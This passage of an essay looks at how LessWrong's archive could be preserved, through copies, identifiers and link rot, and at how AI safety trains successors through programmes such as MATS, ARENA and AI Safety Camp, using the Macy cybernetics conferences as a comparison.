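GreaterWrong shows LessWrong's posts on a separate site but fetches them from LessWrong, so it would probably stop working soon after LessWrong did. The Internet Archive, which saves public web pages, has had trouble with LessWrong because the pages depend on code that runs in the reader's browser. When someone opened a saved page, this code tried to contact servers that did not exist. A developer acknowledged the fault and said it had been on a to-do list for some time. In 2025 Lightcone rebuilt much of the software, which may have helped.

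People who tried to make their own copies have also run into difficulties. In November 2023, a user who wanted to read the site offline reported in *Why is lesswrong blocking wget and curl scrape* that the server refused two common downloading programs. This doesn't seem to have been a policy against copying, since one reply asked people to identify themselves and download slowly, and another recommended copying GreaterWrong instead because its simpler pages are easier to save.

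Researchers hold partial copies, such as Kirchner and colleagues' collection and the Alignment Research Dataset. These preserve a lot of machine-readable text but may leave out things a historian would want, such as votes, images and the order of replies.

Copyright could also slow an effort to rescue the site's writing. Users have understood LessWrong's terms to mean that writers keep the rights to their posts and comments and give the site permission to use them. A library that wanted to republish everything might therefore need to contact thousands of people, many of whom wrote under pseudonyms and have since left.

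### Addresses, edits and deletions

Journals usually give each article a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent number that they register with a central service. If the article moves, the publisher updates the registered address so old references still work. *nightsky81's Shortform* (2026), one user's page of short notes on LessWrong, has labels for its author and title that citation software can read, but no DOI.

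Each LessWrong post has a fixed seventeen-character code in its web address, and each comment has its own code, which is more than many websites offer. Janus could change the title of the post on mode collapse without breaking links to it, and a scholar can cite one comment among hundreds. But the codes only work while somebody maintains the site at lesswrong.com. If the database moved and its new owner did not control that address, every printed reference to LessWrong would stop working, even though the posts still existed.

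A post keeps its address when it is edited, so a later reader who follows a link may not see the words the citing author saw. Deletions are easier to notice. The comments on anaguma's page of short notes include the marker "[comment deleted]", and "[anonymous]" appears in place of some authors' names.

Outside copies make deletion harder to enforce. A Macy speaker could cut an embarrassing sentence before publication but could not recall one that had been printed and sent to libraries. A forum writer can delete a comment years later, and may have a good reason, such as harassment or a disclosure about somebody else. Any library with a copy of the site would need a rule for such cases. It could keep withdrawn comments for historians but hide them from the public for several decades, as archives often do with private letters.

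Arbital was a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its articles. Its developers gave up on it in 2017. The site stayed online, but in its last years it loaded slowly or not at all, and users could no longer log in. In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's wiki. They could do this because people who cared about the articles still had access to the database and a running site to put them on. It is less obvious who would rescue LessWrong's pages if it closed, and Arbital's articles could now be lost with them.

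### The arithmetic of link rot

Link rot is the loss of web pages over time, which breaks references to them. Pew Research Center (2024) found that 38 percent of a sample of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. If pages kept disappearing at that rate, 62 percent would survive each decade. Half would be gone in less than fifteen years, and about 3.5 percent (0.62 to the seventh power) would remain after seventy years, the time since the last Macy volumes were published.

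The rate of loss is unlikely to stay constant. Pages that have lasted ten years may have more careful owners than average, which would slow later losses. But few owners will maintain a site for seventy years, and browsers may stop supporting old formats.

The posts on the Alignment Forum share a database, a web address and a funder, so they will mostly survive or vanish together. This makes Pew's rate a poor basis for a forecast. At that rate, about 70 of the 2,000 posts on the forum in August 2021 would survive seventy years. If the whole forum had a 3.5 percent chance of lasting that long, the average would still be 70 posts, but the actual number would be either about 2,000 or, far more probably, zero.

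Whether the forum's record survives depends on how likely the forum is to close in any one year and on whether anyone else has a copy. The table gives the chance that at least one copy lasts seventy years if every copy faces the same yearly risk of loss and nobody replaces lost copies.

| Yearly risk of losing a copy | One copy | Three separate copies | Five separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 87% | 97% |
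| 2% | 24% | 57% | 75% |
| 5% | 3% | 8% | 13% |

In the bottom row, extra copies help little because nearly all of them fail within seventy years. Replacing lost copies helps far more. Suppose three libraries each have a 5 percent risk of losing their copy in any given year, and once a year they replace any that are missing. The record then disappears only if all three lose their copies in the same year, a 1 in 8,000 chance. The record's chance of surviving seventy years is better than 99 percent.

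The calculation assumes that one failure does not cause another, so GreaterWrong does not count as a separate copy. Two backups that a company stores on the same account do not count as separate copies either.

Print spread copies across separate libraries without any such plan. If a hundred libraries bought a Macy volume and each independently had a 10 percent chance of keeping it for seventy years, the chance that all of them would lose it would be about 1 in 38,000. A book can also survive decades of neglect, while a website needs somebody to pay its bills every year.

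Links from the forum to other sites do break one by one, at a rate closer to Pew's. If a post links to ten pages on unrelated sites, the chance that all ten still work after a decade is less than 1 percent. Some of LessWrong's images are stored on an outside company's servers and could vanish while the text remains. A post that criticises a deleted article, or explains a missing graph, may survive in full and still be hard to understand.

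### What it would take to match a printed volume

LessWrong first needs a complete public copy that other institutions hold. On a forum about Bitcoin, jamesob (2023) compared ways of making one. Anyone can, without asking permission, write a program that visits every page, but such programs break easily and struggle with pages that load in pieces. A program can instead request posts through an interface designed for software, which LessWrong already has. Copying the database itself is the most complete method, but only the site's operators can do that.

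The nLab, a mathematics wiki, has tried this last method. Williamson (2018) considered regular backups in different places the most important protection against disaster. He set up a password-protected page that produces a copy of the database, then asked for volunteers to download it regularly. Lightcone could offer libraries a similar copy after removing private messages, email addresses and the identities of voters. The copy should include earlier versions of posts where they exist, so later readers can see what an author changed.

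Storage would cost very little. Kirchner and colleagues' collection of about 53 million words from the forums and elsewhere would take up roughly 320 megabytes as plain text. LessWrong's busiest month on record added about 9 megabytes. Images would need much more room, but the main expense would be paying a developer to build and maintain the export.

Even if everything were on arXiv, separate copies would still be needed. Baez (2025), in *Backing Up US Federal Databases*, noted that arXiv's network of mirror sites in different countries closed on 15 September 2024. Cloud storage had replaced it, and Baez could not find out whether a full copy still existed in more than one country. All of arXiv took up 2.7 terabytes in March 2023, which fits on one ordinary hard disk, so getting institutions to take responsibility for a copy is harder than paying for the disk.

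Permanent identifiers need not cost much either. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, stores research files and gives them DOIs for free. Lightcone could deposit a yearly snapshot there, along with separate, fixed versions of the posts that scientists cite most. It would also be sensible for Lightcone to sign an agreement with a library now, while it has staff to negotiate one, saying who receives the database and the web address if Lightcone closes. New terms of use could let that library republish future posts, though it might still need the authors' permission for older ones.

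Links to outside pages need regular attention. *Archiving URLs*, an essay on Gwern.net, recommends finding broken links as soon as possible, while copies may still exist in archives or search engines. A program checks every link on that site once a month. Such a check takes little effort, but LessWrong would do better to save a copy of each linked page when a post appears, since some pages will vanish before anyone notices.

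In 2020 Lightcone published *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a set of five small books of essays that did well in the Review of posts from 2018. Sending such books to libraries would give a small part of the forum the same protection that the Macy volumes have. Most posts will never be worth printing, and the comments, which contain many of the objections, are hard to fit on a printed page.

Context is the hardest thing to buy, because somebody has to write it down while people still remember it. A reader in 2090 will need to know what "inner alignment" meant in a given year, which pseudonyms belonged to the same person and why a post caused an argument. Short introductions to the most important posts could explain much of this. The Alignment Journal has considered paying $300 for a reviewer's abstract. At that rate, introductions to the fifty best posts of a year would cost Lightcone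 $15,000.

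## Training successors

Introductions to old posts help only if somebody wants to take up the work. To train successors, a field first has to attract recruits and give them supervised practice, because it is hard to learn from reading alone which problems are worth a year's effort or when a result looks too good. The recruits then need a credential that strangers will accept, such as a doctorate or a reference from a well-known supervisor, and a job that pays them to continue. Some of them also have to become supervisors, or the field will shrink as its first generation of teachers retires.

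### After the Macy conferences

Fremont-Smith's format did not provide for training successors, since the Macy members already had careers and students in their own disciplines. Someone who wanted to become a cybernetician in 1953 could read Wiener's book and the Transactions but would have struggled to find anywhere to study the subject.

Von Foerster created such a place when he founded the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois in 1958, after a sabbatical year with Rosenblueth and McCulloch. Ashby moved there from England after a conference in 1961, and the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela visited frequently. Umpleby names five graduates: Klaus Krippendorff, Alfred Inselberg, Crayton Walker, Roger Conant and himself.

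BCL produced at least one full successor, Umpleby, who earned his doctorate in 1975 and moved to George Washington University. Eric Dent later wrote a doctoral dissertation there, part of which explains why the systems sciences never united, and he and Umpleby published together. The line from the Macy conferences therefore reached a third generation.

By then BCL had closed. According to Umpleby, the Mansfield Amendment, a law meant to calm campuses during the Vietnam War, cut off government money for research without a military purpose, including BCL's. Von Foerster retired in 1976 and moved to California. Cybernetics programmes at other universities also tended to end with their founders, because a programme that depended on one professor's grants and reputation had no permanent post to refill, as a physics department does when a professor retires.

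A professional society might have kept the field together between programmes. The American Society for Cybernetics grew out of a Washington lunch club in 1964. The club's members included people from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and computer companies. They worried about a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union, which was funding the subject generously. McCulloch became the society's first elected president.

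The society soon lost its journal when the publisher won a dispute with its officers in arbitration. The journal continued without them and published mostly engineering, while the society's members were moving towards biology and the social sciences. In the late 1970s the society held no meetings, and a rival group formed in Philadelphia. After the two reunited, membership usually stayed below 400, and the turn to second-order cybernetics then reduced it to about 100. The society still exists and awarded its Norbert Wiener Medal again in 2026.

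### Pickering on the missing social basis

The historian of science Andrew Pickering thinks cybernetics never had what he calls a social basis. His book *The Cybernetic Brain* is about the British cyberneticians, including Ashby and Grey Walter of the Ratio Club. Carrigan's *Cybernetics and the dual-edged sword of disciplinarity* quotes him as saying that the subject came from nowhere as far as established fields and career paths were concerned. It could not impose standards on research or offer newcomers a career, so enthusiasts had to improvise one, as the founders had done.

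Pickering thinks cybernetics also gained from this. Unlike an academic discipline, it could not hold beginners to a set agenda, so it kept an "undisciplined and open-ended vitality" and could grow in unexpected directions. Carrigan's *Cybernetics as a way of life* reproduces a passage in which Pickering describes cybernetics as a form of life, which people practised in mental institutions, businesses, churches, theatres and art museums as well as in universities.

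His argument fits the Ratio Club better than it fits BCL, which belonged to a university and had graduates. BCL lacked permanence more than it lacked a social basis. The vitality is also hard to weigh against the losses. A theatre director who picks up an idea about feedback may use it well, but will not usually teach anyone to find the mistake in von Neumann's calculation.

### Absorption into other fields

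A more favourable view is that cybernetics succeeded by dissolving, because the fields that absorbed its ideas also trained its successors. The professional societies for computing and electrical engineering are far larger and more secure than the American Society for Cybernetics ever was, and one engineering society still has "Cybernetics" in its name. Smaller groups in psychology and medicine also use feedback, for example in biofeedback, which shows patients a measurement of their own bodies so they can learn to change it. Engineering students who learn to design control systems today are taught Wiener's central idea by teachers with permanent posts, and can expect to find jobs that use it.

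This view works best for ideas that already suited some discipline. Umpleby dates the decisive split to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, where people who wanted to understand the brain and how it thinks parted from people who wanted to build useful programs and machines. After that, people interested in cybernetics had little to do with those interested in artificial intelligence.

Each side could train students who were excellent by its own standard, but few departments taught anyone to carry a model from one science to another and notice where it stopped working, as the Macy group had tried to do. Absorption brought the ideas to an enormous number of people but did much less to create the common language Mead had hoped for. The conferences deserve only part of the credit for that spread, since universities would have needed teachers of computing whether or not the Macy group had met.

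### From reading to a job in AI safety

People in AI safety set out to build a career path. It often starts with a student group or with reading, on the forums or elsewhere. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their student group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year, though they call that year an outlier. After this first step, a newcomer can choose among several training programmes.

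AI Safety Camp is the easiest to combine with a job or a degree. Participants work online in teams for about ten hours a week over three months, each team on a project that the organisers chose beforehand. The eleventh camp ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's events listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week, full-time course in London. The first week is optional. Participants build a small language model, look for the mechanisms inside it, train agents by rewarding them, and design tests of what AI models can do. They spend the last week on a project of their own. Those who took the course in mid-2026 thought they would have needed almost ten weeks to learn the material by themselves. One told ARENA that the structure and motivation mattered more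 than the speed, and that the learning might not have happened without them.

MATS is the largest of the established fellowships and the closest to an apprenticeship. Fellows work under an experienced researcher for about twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, and a research manager helps them keep the project on course. They can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded work, and over 80 percent of fellows get it. In 2026 MATS began running three fellowships a year instead of two and added a track for people who want to found organisations and training programmes. The companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months and does not require a doctorate or earlier publications.

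| Programme | Latest published intake | Outcome | Who collected the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 130 participants in early 2024 | 5–10% plausibly become AI safety researchers | Arb Research, at the camp's request |
| ARENA | 571 applicants, 27 starters and 26 finishers, mid-2026 | 6 had full-time jobs in the field arranged | ARENA |
| MATS | About 2,200 applicants for about 120 places, summer 2026 | 75% of alumni work in the field | MATS |
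| Anthropic Fellows | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic | Anthropic |

Programmes such as MATS offer a shorter route from student to teacher than the Macy conferences ever did. Nina Panickssery, then publishing as Nina Rimsky, worked on steering language models as a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger. The paper won an award, Anthropic hired her, and she has since mentored newcomers at MATS and elsewhere. Marius Hobbhahn also trained under Hubinger at MATS, then founded Apollo Research with people he had got to know there. He now mentors at MATS, and he spoke to ARENA's participants in two weeks of its mid-2026 course.

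People often come to these programmes from doctoral study. Twelve of ARENA's 26 finishers held doctorates or were working towards one, and ARENA says many of them hoped to leave academia for AI safety. Johannes Treutlein went from MATS to a doctoral programme at Berkeley, but by 2024 he was working at Anthropic. One early MATS fellow planned to pause a doctorate to work there. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Universities are therefore training many people for the field who will not stay to become professors.

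### How MATS chooses

Fellowships also determine what kind of successors the field will have. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used language models to screen and then score applicants. In the track for experimental work, the score was 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical ability + 0.15 × soft skills. The software then multiplied the research skill mark by 0.85 for applicants whose experience was adjacent to the projects they had applied for, and by 0.60 for those whose experience was distant from them.

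If two applicants earn 8 out of 10 on everything, but one has directly relevant experience and the other comes from a distant field, the first scores 8.0 and the second 0.50 × 4.8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4. About 600 of the highest scorers went on to the next round, in which mentors made their own choices, so a gap of 1.6 points could easily end an application.

Pickering would recognise this as how a discipline chooses its recruits. It is a reasonable way to find people who can be productive within twelve weeks, and MATS says it wants talent that traditional routes overlook. But a psychiatrist with an odd idea about machines, as Ashby was, would start at a disadvantage. By the same standard, most members of the Macy group might have been rated poorly, since hardly any of them had experience directly relevant to the others' work.

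Personal acquaintance also still counts as a credential. Alex Altair, who recently recruited researchers for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Fellowships such as MATS turn some strangers into acquaintances. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS alumni most often credited the programme with improving their skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three, all forms of certification, received 75 mentions in total, more than twice as many as skills.

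### How far to trust the placement figures

The programmes collect most of these figures themselves, and they need good results to attract funding. MATS has the longest record. Its autumn 2026 page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, reports that 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and that 75 percent of alumni now work in alignment, transparency or security. A few months earlier, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* gave just over 527 people and 80 percent. MATS explained in another notice that its 80 percent covered only alumni who had graduated before 2025, so the drop may come from including recent graduates who are still looking for work, rather than from people leaving.

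An older survey shows how much can depend on who replies. In 2024 MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing, and 72 of them (46 percent) answered. MATS reported that 49 percent of respondents had a job or internship in alignment and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Together that is 78 percent of respondents, or about 56 of the roughly 157 alumni. If none of the others who were asked but didn't reply were still in the field, the share among all alumni was 36 percent, and if all of them were, it was 90 percent. The real figure is probably well inside that range, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

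At ARENA, everyone who finished the course answered the survey. Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending. The previous course, in January and February 2026, had 29 participants, four of whom told ARENA at the end that they were being considered for jobs. But a survey on the last day can't show who finds work a year later. The participants also rated their own skills, with no test to check the ratings. Their confidence in evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, which might reflect learning, enthusiasm or both.

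Arb Research, an outside firm with ties to AI Safety Camp, assessed the camp's impact. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin disclose that the camp's organisers commissioned the work and that the firm's directors had attended the camp, though Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently. The estimate that 5 to 10 percent of participants become researchers is low enough to be believable, and would mean 7 to 13 new researchers from a camp of 130. AI Safety Camp quoted a preliminary cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

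People also disagree about which jobs should count as a success. MATS and Anthropic treat a safety job at an AI company as a good outcome. The two organisers of AI Safety Camp wrote that they had come to consider positions at OpenAI net negative and were seriously concerned about those at other AI companies. A separate check of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships found about 30 working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. This figure is rough, because the person who did the check read the profiles by hand and used no formal definition of AI safety work.

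### The forums' share

None of these numbers isolates what the forums contribute, because the programmes start counting when a person applies, and the forums may have influenced that person before then. ARENA, for example, advertises on a job board and in channels that people interested in AI safety already follow, and it prefers applicants who know something about the subject.

Transformer reports that many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field. This is evidence that the writing recruited people, but it comes only from those who stayed. Many others presumably read the same essays and went into other work. Among the early MATS alumni, a LessWrong post was the most common kind of publication, and 45 percent had written one. This shows where trainees publish, but is little evidence of how they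 first came to the subject.

People surveyed about particular influences tend to favour face-to-face teaching. Most early MATS alumni named their mentors and the other fellows as major sources of value. ARENA's participants repeatedly said they learnt most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. In an earlier survey by the researcher Daniel Filan, AI Safety Camp came top for average usefulness, according to the camp's organisers. This average measures how much a programme helped the people who used it, so a small camp can score higher than a website that helped thousands of readers a little.

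There is more direct evidence for the camp than for the forums. An Apollo Research employee commented on one of AI Safety Camp's funding appeals that the sixth camp had brought them into the field and that no other formal programme could have done so. They added that five colleagues had also attended. Comparable evidence about LessWrong would require asking new researchers where they first encountered the subject, what persuaded them, who taught them and who told them about their job. It would also help to ask people who read the forum for a year and then lost interest.

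Only 33 of the 218 MATS fellows in the hand-checked profiles had done another fellowship first, so the programmes are less of a sequence than a list of them suggests. Nine had moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Most fellows came from universities, jobs or private study, where a forum's influence is hardest to see.

### Ahmed and colleagues on passing on a culture

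Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and use qualitative methods to examine how it sustains itself. They analyse web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, but do not try to measure how many people each one brings in.

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" illustrates the process with an imaginary student, who joins a university group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people discuss AI and the future of humanity. These discussions persuade the student to pursue a career in reducing the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Three other practices strengthen the forums' effect. Forecasts can make the danger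 seem close, papers turn a general worry into technical problems, and prizes pay newcomers to work on questions the community has already chosen.

They criticise the community for fusing moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Newcomers learn what matters and what is true from the same people, and later take both into companies, universities and policy organisations. Funding speeds this up. The critics point to the Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried supported many such projects in 2022, and note that the community stayed strong after his exchange went bankrupt.

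The criticism identifies a real weakness in training that takes place among friends and funders, but it could also apply to medicine or ecology, whose students learn values along with facts. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave parallel communities such as AI ethics out of their analysis, so they cannot show that AI safety fuses values and facts more than other fields do. The worries also predate the forums. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on their account, also cites Wiener's 1960 warning that machines might come to dominate people.

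When a LessWrong user posted the abstract and introduction there, the few comments were about how hard the text was to read and how to format it. Perhaps the people best placed to answer the argument never saw it, or did not think it worth answering.

### A replacement calculation

If *N* people work in a field and a share *d* of them leaves each year, the field needs *N* × *d* newcomers a year to stay the same size. To grow at a yearly rate *g*, it needs another *N* × *g*.

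If a career in cybernetics lasts thirty years, about one person in thirty leaves every year. A society of 400 members would then need about 13 recruits a year to keep its size, or 240 over the 18 years between the founding of BCL and von Foerster's retirement. Umpleby names five graduates. Even if there were ten times as many, BCL would have supplied only about a fifth of the recruits, and it supplied none after it closed.

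For AI safety, the calculation requires an estimate of the field's size. In a 2025 LessWrong post, an analyst listed the known organisations and estimated the number of full-time staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The totals were about 600 people in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21 percent a year, and the number of other staff by about 30 percent.

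These are rough guesses. Commenters found one organisation listed twice and thought the figure for Google DeepMind was too low. One noted that each revision had also raised the numbers for past years, and suggested that the current numbers might be too low by half or more. A count of organisations can also miss people who work alone, as 29 percent of the early MATS respondents did.

At these growth rates, a field of 1,100 people adds about 276 a year (126 in technical work and 150 elsewhere). The table also includes replacements for those who leave.

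| Share leaving each year | Newcomers needed to stay at 1,100 | Newcomers needed to keep growing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (thirty-year careers) | 37 | 313 |
| 10% | 110 | 386 |
| 20% | 220 | 496 |

MATS can meet a large part of this need. It reported a total of 446 fellows around the start of 2026, and by autumn the total was 631, an increase of 185. If 75 percent of these new fellows work in the field, MATS adds about 139 people a year, enough to keep the field at its 2025 size if no more than 12.6 percent of its people leave each year. If 10 percent leave, MATS provides a little over a third of the people needed for continued growth.

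Some fellows would have entered the field anyway. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA already worked in AI safety or had come from other fellowships, and the same is no doubt true of many at MATS. If half of the 139 MATS fellows would have entered the field without the programme, its net contribution is about 70 people, enough to offset a loss of only 6.3 percent a year. Adding up the intakes of all the programmes would overstate the number of people trained, because about a fifth of the 647 fellows had attended more than one. The share leaving each year is the least certain number, because the programmes publish where their alumni work but not how long they stay.

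Mentors seem easier to replace. MATS had about 100 of them for the summer of 2026. If ten left every year, only about one in fourteen of the 139 new people would have to become a mentor. But early alumni reported getting less from mentors who had little time or experience, so a programme that expands quickly by promoting recent graduates may teach its new participants less well.

### If the funders or the companies withdrew

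MATS pays each fellow $1,250 a week and provides $2,000 a week for computing. Over twelve weeks that comes to $39,000 per fellow, or about $4.7 million for 120 fellows, excluding housing, meals, offices and staff. Three cohorts a year would cost about $14 million on the same terms. Transformer describes MATS and ARENA as dependent on a small, closely connected group of donors with links to effective altruism. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research.

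AI Safety Camp has already faced such a withdrawal on a small scale. In early 2024 its organisers warned that the camp would probably end if they could not find money, because a programme is hard to restart once the people who run it have moved on. Donors had offered $7,000, and the organisers needed another $21,000 to run even a minimal camp the following year. The camp was able to survive because its participants work online and part-time, and it was running again in 2026. Without its donors, MATS would have to become much more like the camp, though 30 percent of its early alumni said they would have come without a stipend.

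If the companies withdrew, the field would lose jobs, mentors and access to the most advanced models. MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month of computing power, which few university supervisors could match. But the companies also hire many people who might otherwise have taught at universities, and some of them might return to universities.

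The student groups would still be there, and so would the forums' posts, as long as somebody paid for the servers. Research that resembles ordinary machine learning would probably survive best. Most recent conference papers on safety have no detectable tie to the organised safety community, so many of their authors presumably have other employers and supervisors. Agent foundations, which those conferences hardly cover, would be in much the same position as cybernetics after BCL closed. A student who wanted to learn agent foundations would have the old posts and any of their authors who still had time to answer questions.
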